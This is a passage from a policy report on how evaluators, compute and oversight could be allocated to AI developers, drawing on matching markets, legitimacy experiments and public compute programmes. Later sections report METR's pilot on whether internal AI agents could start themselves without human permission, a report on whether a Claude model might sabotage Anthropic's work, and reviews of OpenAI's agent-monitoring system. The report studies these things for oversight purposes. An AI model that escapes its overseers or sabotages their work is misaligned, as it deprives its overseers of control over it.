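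The deferred acceptance procedure always finds a stable allocation in a simple market like this one. Both evaluators, Ash and Birch, apply to North. North provisionally keeps Ash and rejects Birch, who then applies to South and is accepted. All matches remain provisional until the rejections stop. North won't later drop Ash for Birch, because it has already considered both and preferred Ash.

#### Stability and leniency

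The example doesn't specify why the developers prefer Ash. If Ash is the better scientist, the stable allocation is harmless. If Ash writes gentler reports, the allocation gives the leading developer the gentlest evaluator, as would happen if North chose and paid its own auditor. An allocation is stable if the parties will not undo it, whether or not the public should want it.

The Gujarat scheme produced better reports by ignoring what the plants wanted, and it could do this because the law made them accept the result. An allocating body without legal power has to give some weight to developers' preferences or they will bypass it, but the more weight it gives them, the closer its assignments come to the developers' own choices. This is less of a problem if developers want the evaluator that outsiders trust most, as they might if insurers or government buyers considered who did the evaluation.

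Stability doesn't help when a developer would rather have no evaluator, because the definition requires the body to assign that developer none. It is useful for deciding which evaluator goes to which developer once something else has persuaded developers to accept one.

### The British medical matches

The job market for new doctors was a good test of the theory. By 1944, American hospitals were hiring interns two years before the job began, because each feared losing good students to hospitals that hired sooner. Economists call this drift towards earlier hiring unravelling. From 1952, a central office collected ranked lists from students and hospitals and used them to match students to jobs. Taking part was voluntary, yet for about two decades around 95% of American medical graduates entered and took the job they were matched with.

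Many British regions set up their own matches from the 1960s, when students there were also committing to employers far too early. Nobody yet knew that the American procedure produced stable results, so regions chose different rules, largely by chance. In *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, Roth (1991) compared the seven schemes whose rules he could establish in enough detail.

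| Scheme and start | Rule | Stable? | What happened by 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1966 | Priority | No | Failed repeatedly and closed around 1981 |
| Newcastle, 1967 | Priority | No | Closed in 1981 |
| Edinburgh, 1967 | Priority | No | Gave way to a new scheme in 1969 |
| Edinburgh, 1969 | Deferred acceptance | Yes | Still running |
| Cardiff, about 1971 | Deferred acceptance | Yes, with rare exceptions | Still running |
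| London Hospital, 1973 | Highest total score | No | Still running |
| Cambridge, 1978 | Highest total score | No | Still running |

Newcastle's priority rule shows how an allocation rule that seems sensible can fail. The office multiplied a student's ranking of a consultant (a senior doctor with a job to fill) by the consultant's ranking of the student, and filled the jobs with the lowest products first. A student and consultant who ranked each other fourth had a product of 16. Another student ranked the same consultant first and got the job with a product of 15, even though the consultant had ranked that student only fifteenth.

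A consultant who had been through this once would find a good student early the next year and agree that each would rank the other first. The product of their two rankings would then be 1, which guaranteed that they would be paired. Each private agreement also made the match riskier for those who had not made one, because the people they ranked highest might already be taken. By the end, up to 80% of participants in Newcastle were listing only a first choice. The region had made the match the only official way to fill its jobs, but this did not help because consultants and students were making the real decisions beforehand.

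An allocating body for AI could have the same problem. OpenAI had already signed its four assessors in November 2026, so a body that began work the following year would have to assign from those who were left. Similarly, a large developer can contract to rent next year's compute before an allocating body has decided who should get it.

#### The unstable schemes that survived

The schemes at Cambridge and the London Hospital gave points for high rankings and chose the set of matches with the largest total. They could separate a student and consultant who had ranked each other first, which made private agreements less reliable. Their results could still be unstable.

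Roth notes that these were the two smallest markets, each serving a single medical school. The organisers had no legal right to stop a student from declining a job, but one organiser told him that declining would be "considered pretty bad form", and the students knew this. Roth also thinks participants may have learned to adjust their lists until the results became roughly stable, but he lacked the data to tell which explanation was right.

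The social explanation is encouraging for a body that would deal with only a few developers. But a new doctor who snubbed a consultant might keep meeting that person for the next thirty years, and would also need references. A developer that turns down an evaluator risks much less by causing offence.

An allocation can also be easier to undo when few parties are involved. Students in the British matches needed two jobs each, one in medicine and one in surgery, so a group of several students and consultants could sometimes gain by swapping even when no single pair could. Roth thinks such groups mattered little because they were so hard to find and organise. Four AI developers and their evaluators could arrange a swap in one meeting, so an allocating body would need an allocation that neither pairs nor larger groups could gain by changing.

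Seven schemes are a small sample, and the regions differed in more than their rules. Edinburgh is the best evidence for Roth's explanation because the same city tried both kinds of scheme, although other things there may have changed between 1967 and 1969.

#### The laboratory version

In *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (2000), Kagel and Roth removed the regional differences from the comparison by running a laboratory experiment at the University of Pittsburgh. Each main session had twelve participants, six as firms and six as workers. Half of each side were desirable partners, worth about $15 to whoever matched with them, and the rest were worth about $5. Each firm could make only one offer in each of three periods. Both members of a pair lost $2 if they matched in the first period and $1 if they matched in the second, but anyone who waited until the third risked ending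 up unmatched.

The participants first played ten markets without a central match, and they increasingly matched early. The researchers then replaced the last period with a central match and ran fifteen more markets. Three sessions used Newcastle's priority rule and three used deferred acceptance. The instructions were identical, and participants did not know which rule their session used.

In the last five markets, early matching cost an average of $1.74 per market under deferred acceptance and $6.14 under the Newcastle rule. Since the rule was the only difference, the choice of rule can cause a central match to fail. But the gap depended on the stakes. In sessions where the researchers cut the value of a match between two desirable partners by $5, early deals fell sharply under both rules, and neither rule's results changed much after that.

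Giving secrets to the wrong evaluator may harm a developer greatly, so AI is probably closer to the high-stakes version. The laboratory markets were also about as large as a market for AI evaluators would be. But the participants had no reason to avoid being matched with anyone, and avoiding a match may be the first option an AI developer would consider.

Workers learned faster than firms under deferred acceptance. Desirable workers came to refuse all of the earliest offers, but firms kept making them. Kagel and Roth suggest that organisers of such markets should pay more attention to the workers. The equivalent for AI would be to persuade evaluators to turn down private deals, which may be easier than persuading developers not to offer them, particularly if the evaluators' donors agree.

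#### A match with a contract behind it

The American residency match once relied on goodwill, but its results are now binding. Applicants and hospitals still interview each other and submit ranked lists, as Niederle and Roth describe. They first sign an agreement that requires the hospital to offer the job and the applicant to take it, unless the private non-profit that runs the match grants a waiver. If an applicant or training programme breaks the agreement, the non-profit can bar them from future matches. Since 2013 it has generally required a programme that fills any job through a national match to fill all its jobs that way. The match has also faced an antitrust suit.

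The contract is strong because there are few good jobs outside the match. American states require at least some residency training for a medical licence, so a young doctor who loses access to the match may lose a career. In the compliance condition, the value of staying in (*v*) is very large, partly because of the licensing laws. A developer could sign the same kind of agreement with an allocating body, but would lose much less if it were excluded.

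Even stable matches sometimes collapse. Law firms in Vancouver abandoned one in 1995, and periodontists left another in 1997. American hospitals used a match to hire trainee gastroenterologists from 1986 to 1997. After they abandoned it, hiring dates soon moved to well over a year before the job began, Niederle and Roth report in *Unraveling Reduces the Scope of an Entry Level Labor Market*. They also note that most central matches last once established.

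### Authority that people have chosen

Matching theory takes preferences as given, but people may also obey a decision they dislike because they accept the authority of the person who made it. *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) tested this with farmers in Uganda. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* gives the sample as 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives, whose members also depended on one another outside the experiment.

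The farmers played a public goods game. Each player gets some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The organisers double the pot and share it equally among all players. In a group of ten, a player who puts in one token gets back only a fifth of a token from it, so the selfish choice is to put in nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone puts in all their tokens.

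In some groups a monitor could punish players who contributed too little. The researchers let some of these groups elect their monitor and chose the monitor by lottery in others. Contributions rose when there was a monitor, and rose more when the group had elected one. Grossman and Baldassarri reported the same pattern in a longer follow-up paper. According to Washington Monthly's *how politics can make people cooperate* (2013), they also found that, in the farmers' own organisations, members who considered their leaders legitimate cooperated more. This last finding is only a correlation, and farmers may well think better of their leaders when the cooperative is already running smoothly.

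Monitors chosen by lottery had the same power to punish as elected ones, so the experiment shows that acceptance can make a given power more effective. This fits the argument that legitimacy adds to the terms in the compliance condition. The experiment doesn't show that an elected monitor with no power to punish would have raised contributions.

#### When a vote makes things worse

Other experiments give reasons to be careful about letting developers choose their own overseer. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, grouped people by how cooperative they had been in an earlier game. The uncooperative groups contributed a great deal when the researchers imposed rules with heavy punishments, but failed to reach high cooperation when they could vote on how the rules developed.

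If developers in a race resemble the uncooperative groups, they might elect an overseer who asks very little of them. But people will sometimes give power to a strict enforcer. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could transfer their power to punish to someone else. Those who cooperated but disliked punishing gave their power to players willing to punish. Their groups kept cooperating, while groups that left punishment to individuals did not. The result seems to depend on having enough players who want the rules to work.

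How enforcers are paid also matters. *Punishment*, a research review, describes an experiment in Liberia by Beekman and colleagues in which leaders' punishments raised cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from each punishment. Gujarat's auditors also received a flat fee, at least in the first year. An allocating body that kept the fines it imposed would invite suspicion that it was looking for violations.

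*Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis which found that punishment by peers generally worked better than punishment by a central authority, except when the authority was elected. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) varied how accurately players could see what others had contributed. Peers often punished people who had cooperated. A central punisher avoided this mistake but did not increase cooperation overall. An AI body would also have to work with uncertain evidence, particularly when a developer has redacted some of it.

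All these games used small stakes and individual players, so the direction of the effects is probably a better guide than their size.

### What makes a distant body seem legitimate

Few people ever vote for the head of an international organisation, so political scientists use survey experiments to find out what makes such bodies acceptable. They give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same organisation and compare how much confidence each group expresses in it.

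Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg published one of the broadest such studies in 2019. They surveyed people in four countries in different regions about economic, security and climate organisations. They varied whether the descriptions presented an organisation's procedures and results as democratic, expert or fair. Both procedures and results affected people's confidence in the organisations, and no single quality explained it. More of the qualities mattered for economic organisations than for climate organisations.

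Both procedure and results mattered, which fits Vivien Schmidt's view, but the variation between fields means that people may not judge an allocating body in the same way. Respondents also already knew something about trade or climate change, whereas few people have a fixed idea of how to assign an AI evaluator.

In a later study of almost 10,000 people in three countries, Dellmuth and Tallberg varied who praised or criticised an international organisation. Statements from governments and civil society groups influenced respondents more than the organisation's own did, and criticism had more effect than praise. An allocating body's own statements could therefore do little to defend it if a government or a respected safety group called its assignments biased.

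These respondents had nothing to lose from the organisations' decisions. Their answers can help predict whether a body will have public support when it confronts a developer, but the developer may view the body quite differently.

### Polls on testing AI

Polls on AI find strong public support for testing. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group. About seven in ten said independent experts should conduct safety tests, more than chose the government or the companies themselves. Four in five chose keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, over developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

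In a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, roughly three in four Californians said that the government should require testing of advanced AI models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The article does not give the exact question or the number of people surveyed, so the figure is only a rough guide, and California may not be typical of the country.

An allocating body could supply the independent experts that Gallup's respondents preferred, but it could not impose the legal requirement that Carnegie's respondents wanted. Neither survey shows that people would accept a private organisation choosing the experts, since someone can favour outside testing and still want a public official to decide who does it.

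Approving of testing in a poll is also easy because respondents don't have to pay for the evaluator, reveal trade secrets or lose six weeks of training while a rival carries on. Even when Gallup asked about slower development, respondents gave up nothing by answering. People who strongly favour testing may care more about prices or healthcare when they vote, and may keep using an AI product whose maker has refused an evaluator.

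A company will take such opinions seriously if it expects somebody to act on them, whether legislators who might pass a law, customers who might leave or employees who might object. In the earlier illustration, the racing developer obeyed only when the chance of a backer imposing the penalty reached about 17%. If a poll showing that three quarters of people want testing raised that chance from 10% to 20%, the developer would obey, but if the chance stayed at 10% because the legislature was deadlocked, the developer would defy the body.

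## How compute programmes for AI allocate and enforce

Public programmes that allocate AI compute seldom need a new law to enforce their rules, because they or their partners control the machines. Four of the largest are the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, the European Union's EuroHPC, the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the IndiaAI Mission. Governments fund all four, which gives them more backing than a private allocating body would have. But their everyday power over users comes from being able to close accounts, which a private organisation with its own machines could also do.

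### Four public programmes

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but NSF is now making NAIRR permanent. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NAIRR mostly coordinates machines owned by others, including universities, federal laboratories and companies.

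Applicants to the NAIRR Pilot must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, such as a university, a non-profit or, in some cases, a company. Dahan (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, explains that reviewers consider whether a project fits NAIRR's priorities, is feasible and ready to start, and needs NAIRR's machines. They also consider the team's experience and whether it has justified the amount of compute it requests. At least two reviewers read each proposal. A committee with a member from every provider then matches successful proposals to machines and may change the amount of compute, so providers have a say in who uses their hardware.

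In the UK, the research funder UKRI awards time on AIRR. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes. Newcomers can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Small and medium-sized companies can get up to 20,000. Larger projects in fields such as nuclear fusion and medical research can ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million. The award provides machine time but no money, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*.

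Reviewing all these applications takes a lot of work. UKRI has required applicants to one scheme to take part in a trial of distributed peer review, in which they assess one another's proposals. This supplies plenty of knowledgeable reviewers, but each has a reason to score competing proposals low.

EuroHPC is a partnership between the EU, participating countries and industry. It allocates the EU's share of time on a network of supercomputers, and the host countries allocate the rest. By October 2025 it had selected 19 AI Factories, centres that combine access to these machines with technical help, especially for startups. Companies can apply through three routes: a simple entry route, a "fast lane" for up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and a slower route for larger requests. In its big calls for proposals, EuroHPC scores each proposal on excellence, likely impact and the quality of its plan.

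The IndiaAI Mission works more like a discount scheme. The government picks private cloud companies by tender, and approved startups, researchers, students and public bodies rent chips from them through a government portal. The state pays up to 40% of the price.

| Programme | Main capacity | Size of an award | What a rule-breaker can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | About 1,360 recent Nvidia chips on federally supported machines, plus older chips and donations | Set case by case, for up to a year | Project, remaining hours and login |
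| EuroHPC (EU) | Several large supercomputers, including JUPITER with about 24,000 chips | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours in the fast lane, more by the slower route | Account at the host centre |
| AIRR (UK) | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, plus the Zenith machine in Cambridge | 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Account and unreleased hours |
| IndiaAI | About 38,000 chips in late 2025 | A discount of up to 40% | Discount and rented machines |

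The chip counts are only roughly comparable, because other scientists share many of the machines and the chips vary in speed. Demand is even harder to compare. Bruch reports that NAIRR's pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, but that figure excludes those it turned away. The UK government offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in its 2026 call for large projects, enough for only five projects of the maximum size. It has promised to expand the country's compute twenty-fold in five years, according to its *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025).

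### From application to suspended account

In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) recommend that applicants show the arithmetic behind their requests, and warn that requests often fail without it. For example, if an American university group wants to train 100 small models and its earlier work shows that each takes about 500 GPU-hours, it would ask NAIRR for 100 × 500 = 50,000 GPU-hours.

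The group submits a three-page proposal, and reviewers approve it in one of their roughly monthly rounds. The matching committee sends the project to Vista, a machine at TACC with 608 suitable chips. The group gets a decision within three months of applying, and TACC then takes one to three weeks to set up accounts for the named members. The group has a year to use its hours and must submit progress reports and make its results public.

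If a member of the group lends the login to a friend's startup, TACC's policies allow it to deactivate the login and suspend or cancel the project and its allocation. An administrator can do all this from a keyboard, and the group's next job won't start. The group may lose more if it also uses ACCESS, an older NSF programme that allocates some of the same machines. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, a user who breaks a provider's rules can lose access to both ACCESS and the providers' machines.

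A compute programme does not have to persuade an insurer or minister to act. A group denied compute can dispute the decision, but its models stay untrained in the meantime. AFRINIC was in the opposite position, because Cloud Innovation kept its internet addresses while it fought the registry in court.

UKRI also makes it harder to misuse a large award. It expects applicants to have tried the machine on a smaller award, and otherwise treats the first month as a test. It releases the full hours only once the project has proved feasible. A user who breaks the rules in the first month therefore gains little and risks losing most of the award.

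The Indian discount gives the government less power over users, because a startup that loses it can rent similar chips elsewhere at full price. If a chip-hour costs 100 rupees and the state pays 40, the startup would then pay 100 rupees instead of 60. That increase may ruin a small company, but a well-funded one can afford it.

Rejected applicants have few ways to challenge the decision. The steps that Dahan describes do not include an appeal, but NAIRR accepts proposals at any time, so a rejected group can try again. EuroHPC is an EU body, so its applicants can complain about maladministration to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate and recommend a remedy but cannot award machine time. Universities accept these limits partly because they lose only an opportunity when they are refused, but a company told to switch off its own machines would expect a much fuller hearing.

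### Machines that companies can take back

NAIRR has more than 25 private partners, according to NSF. One of them, the cloud company Voltage Park, announced in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that it would give a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to running about 114 chips for a year. This is generous for academics, but the company still controls the machines.

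Donors sometimes stop providing compute. In September 2025 Michael and Middelkoop listed three of the six cloud offers, those from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, as "On Pause", and Dahan's list in January 2026 was the same. The pauses show that a programme can list a well-known donor for months while having no machines to offer from it. Neither presentation gives a reason for them, so they are not evidence of a dispute.

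A programme can punish a research group because the group needs its machines, but it has no similar hold over a donor such as Google, which would lose only some goodwill by leaving. The programme may even avoid decisions that would annoy a donor, for fear that it will leave. For example, a team that wants to expose flaws in a company's model might worry about applying for compute to a committee that includes that company. NAIRR offers some protection, since applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the private partners.

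An allocating body that relied on donations would need contracts with donors lasting at least as long as its grants, or enough machines of its own to finish projects a donor abandoned. Public money is steadier, as is a dedicated charge like California's proposed surcharge for CalCompute, the state's planned public cluster.

### What administrators cannot see

Administrators can punish only the breaches that someone notices. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studied how the UK allocates research computing and found that the operators know little about what users do with it.

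The researchers interviewed seven organisations at length between February and June 2026, including the government department responsible for AIRR. They also surveyed ten people, mostly system administrators, facility managers and funders, so the survey provides little evidence about ordinary users. To simulate how different rules for ordering jobs would perform, they asked British operators for anonymised job records, but none could release any in time because of privacy concerns and the effort involved. The simulations instead used public records from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University in Indiana that also serves NAIRR.

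Jobs used only about a quarter of Anvil's capacity under every scheduling rule, which was too little for a good test, so the researchers generated artificial workloads with more competition for capacity. When they served these jobs in order of arrival, the average wait was 113 minutes. Better rules reduced it to between 81 and 83 minutes, about the same as a schedule made with every job known in advance. The study concludes that operators should adjust their existing scheduling software rather than replace it.

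Short queues can hide a lot of waste, however. In another simulation, 500 jobs each had a deadline and an invented scientific value. A schedule with full information finished all of them on time. Ordinary rules finished about 340 and delivered only two thirds of the value, even though their average wait was shorter. These figures come from single runs on invented workloads, so they indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

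The study's main warning is that most operators record how long a user reserved a chip, but not whether the chip did useful work. Users also ask for more time than they need, because the system may stop a job that exceeds its requested time. A programme with such records cannot tell whether a team used its grant productively or for the purpose it described. For example, a group that won time for cancer research but trained a commercial chatbot might never be caught.

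Zachariadis and colleagues recommend a common standard for recording what each job requested and consumed, at an estimated cost of about £140,000. They also want programmes to record their reasons for refusing requests. Users who repeatedly asked for too much would lose some priority, with penalties that rise gradually and can be appealed. DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists, already lets unused credits expire each quarter and reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%.

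Gradual penalties have a good record in managing other shared resources. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats public compute as a shared resource like a fishery or an irrigation system. The economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that managed such resources for generations tended to monitor use and start with mild penalties. They also let users help change the rules, which few research groups can do at a national computing centre.

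Better records would not settle what makes an allocation fair. The people whom Zachariadis and colleagues consulted variously mentioned scientific merit, equal access, each funder's contribution and national priorities. If national priorities decided the allocation, a group with an excellent proposal in an unfashionable field could lose and reasonably think the decision unfair, but would still have to obey it.

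### Why a refused grant does not restrain a leading developer

The public programmes have far less compute than the leading companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that NAIRR's first machines had the combined power of about 5,000 H100 chips. Meta planned to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. Almost nine tenths of NAIRR's capacity was in a single supercomputer, Summit, which was about to close.

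NAIRR has added newer machines since then, but the companies' computing capacity has grown much faster. By 2025, the first Memphis data centre of xAI (now SpaceXAI) held about 200,000 AI chips. A cluster that large would use up all 8 million GPU-hours in the UK's 2026 call in 40 hours, and the largest single award in seven hours. JUPITER, Europe's biggest machine, has about an eighth as many chips.

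The leading developers therefore have no reason to apply, and a refusal would not slow them down. Michael and Middelkoop list two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, among the companies that supply services to NAIRR's researchers.

Compute grants can influence smaller developers. In 2025 the IndiaAI Mission promised 4,096 H100s to Sarvam, a startup it had chosen to build an Indian language model. A company in Sarvam's position might well accept an outside evaluator as a condition of the award. This would give the allocating body useful practice, but it would not cover the most capable models.

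### Cutting off rented compute

To limit what a leading developer does, a body needs power over compute that the developer already has. Heim and colleagues say cloud companies could help by recording who uses their machines and how much, checking that customers are doing what they claim, and cutting off those who break the rules. They also see a separate role for cloud companies in protecting customers' models from theft.

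The record-keeping is fairly simple. To estimate the size of a training run, a cloud company can multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed, the share of that speed the customer achieves, and the time. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a customer runs 10,000 of them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of full speed, the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

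A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the reporting system was well established.

Cloud companies can probably recognise a large training run, but Heim and colleagues point out that these companies cannot tell what data a customer is using, or whether the customer has run a required safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. So cloud companies could help enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but not a rule against training a model for a particular purpose.

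Cloud companies can easily cut off a whole account, and already do. They could also take milder steps, such as giving the customer fewer chips or delaying a job until the paperwork arrives. In 2024, they could not switch off one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work alone unless they inspected the customer's code or data.

Customers could try to evade a limit by splitting their work among cloud companies. If the developer in the example rented 10,000 chips from each of four companies, each would record 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, while the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues therefore want companies to report in a standard form so that somebody can add up the figures. They also point out that large training runs needed chips in the same place, which makes it hard to spread one run over several suppliers. That obstacle may be shrinking, since Google trained the largest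 of its first Gemini models across more than one of its own data centres.

Most of this scheme assumes that a government makes the rules, but Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies could also write safety conditions into their terms of service. A private allocating body might ask cloud companies to require every large customer to respect the body's caps. A customer that exceeded a cap would then breach its contract, and the cloud company could reduce its service without waiting for a regulator.

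But a cloud company that enforced the condition alone could lose customers to its rivals. If all the cloud companies agreed to enforce it together, they could face an antitrust suit like the one against the AI developers. A customer might also move its work to a country where no cloud company had signed up, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential.

### Developers with their own data centres

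Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover companies that supply their own compute, so that a developer cannot avoid them by calling its training runs "internal". This closes the gap formally, but the developer would be keeping records on itself, checking them and deciding whether to cut off its own compute.

A developer in that position could report a false total. It could also move chips from serving customers to training a new model, and an outsider who watched only the electricity meter might not notice. Embedded evaluators might notice if the developer let them see how it was using the chips.

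While complying with the cap, a developer's researchers could continue small experiments, as Anthropic's have during its delay, and improve their training methods. Once the cap expired, they could build a better model with the same number of operations. A cap on large runs therefore delays progress by less than its full length.

Chip makers could put pressure on these developers by refusing to sell them new hardware. But chips already in a data centre keep working for years, so a refusal would affect them much more slowly than a lock built into the chip.

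### Proposals for a slower pace

The chief executives who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 were relying on each other's word. Dario Amodei has suggested two kinds of law, a limit on compute and a limit on capability, which would need different enforcement. Enforcing a compute limit would require somebody to count operations in every large data centre, including those that developers own. Cloud companies could do much of that work. Enforcing a capability limit would require evaluators with audit access to measure what a model can do while it is still in training, and experts would have to agree on whether it had exceeded the limit.

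A treaty could go much further. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

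This limit is very low by current standards. A British research group that spent the maximum award of 1.4 million GPU-hours on a single model, at 40% of full speed, would use about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or twice the limit. UKRI could already enforce the limit on that group by refusing to release the hours. For a company with 200,000 chips in its own building, the treaty assumes that inspectors can get in and find hidden clusters, and that governments will shut down some of their most valuable companies if they cheat.

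The draft also depends on its limit staying effective. As training methods improve, developers can produce the same capability with fewer operations, so governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly or restrict the research that makes it obsolete. A private body could count chips for such a treaty and might be more acceptable to both sides than either government's inspectors. But it could not make either government sign, or shut down the machines of a government that withdrew.

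## How outside evaluators have gained access to AI developers

The managers of a public supercomputer can enforce their rules by closing a user's account, but outside evaluators have no such power over AI developers. Until 2026, developers usually let evaluators test a new model for a short time around its release. Several developers have since agreed to much wider access, though mostly for evaluators they picked themselves.

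### Testing models around their release

AI developers have worked voluntarily with government institutes in Britain and the United States that test advanced AI. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding that gave the American institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

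OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got an early look at ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's team first studied how the system was built, then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. OpenAI had good reason to welcome expert help with a product it wanted to sell. A voluntary agreement would come under more strain if a government tester wanted to delay a launch.

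Private evaluators often got less access. While preparing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage saying that the team could not reliably judge the risks without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning, which is extra training that can bring out hidden abilities. METR later said that no developer had formally committed to giving it access.

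Access has also come late. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo Research to assess GPT-4o only after releasing the text version. In 2025, METR complained that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. But evaluators who start after a launch cannot influence it, and those who have to rush may miss what a longer test would have found.

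#### Permission to publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes the company's usual terms for outside assessors. Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their work before publication to protect confidential information and check the facts. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results.

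The contract excerpts OpenAI included are stricter than this summary suggests. They define confidential information to include all outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself. An assessor therefore needed written permission to publish its main evidence and could not freely tell readers what restrictions it had accepted.

Anthropic was already giving METR somewhat more freedom. For a 2025 review of one of its risk reports, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. In 2026 Anthropic showed METR the unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) published an assessment of the redactions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

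In all three cases, however, Anthropic wrote the report and METR checked it, so Anthropic decided which questions to answer.

### METR's pilot with four developers

For its pilot in February and March 2026, METR chose the question. It wanted to know whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set themselves running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered each company's internal use of AI, not a product it was about to release. METR followed this procedure:

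1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have some of it redacted or made anonymous.
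4. METR wrote a public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made small corrections and additions but did not ask for approval.
5. METR published the report, which the companies had no right to block.

This gave METR more editorial freedom than its earlier agreements, but companies could still avoid embarrassment by leaving the pilot, which they could do without any announcement until they approved the release of their information. The public report would have looked the same if a fifth company had joined, received a damning private report and left.

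METR acknowledged this and other weaknesses. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR said that its work depends on good relations with developers. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

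### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders a more urgent reason to investigate inside OpenAI. The company brought in METR, which sent two of its own staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

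OpenAI and the investigators had planned for the work to take two days. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, it grew to three visits, and the investigators received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last one, after pointing out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have written their report from the incomplete set.

OpenAI redacted some non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that their worry about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident had affected their drafting and redactions.

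Six days allowed only a first look. METR had said in July that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Investigators would need to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and work out whether the company's planned remedies addressed the cause.

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after a plane crash, and suggested a law to compel companies if they did not agree.

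METR and Redwood accepted even tighter terms for a separate pilot at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and OpenAI lent them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

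### The promises of September

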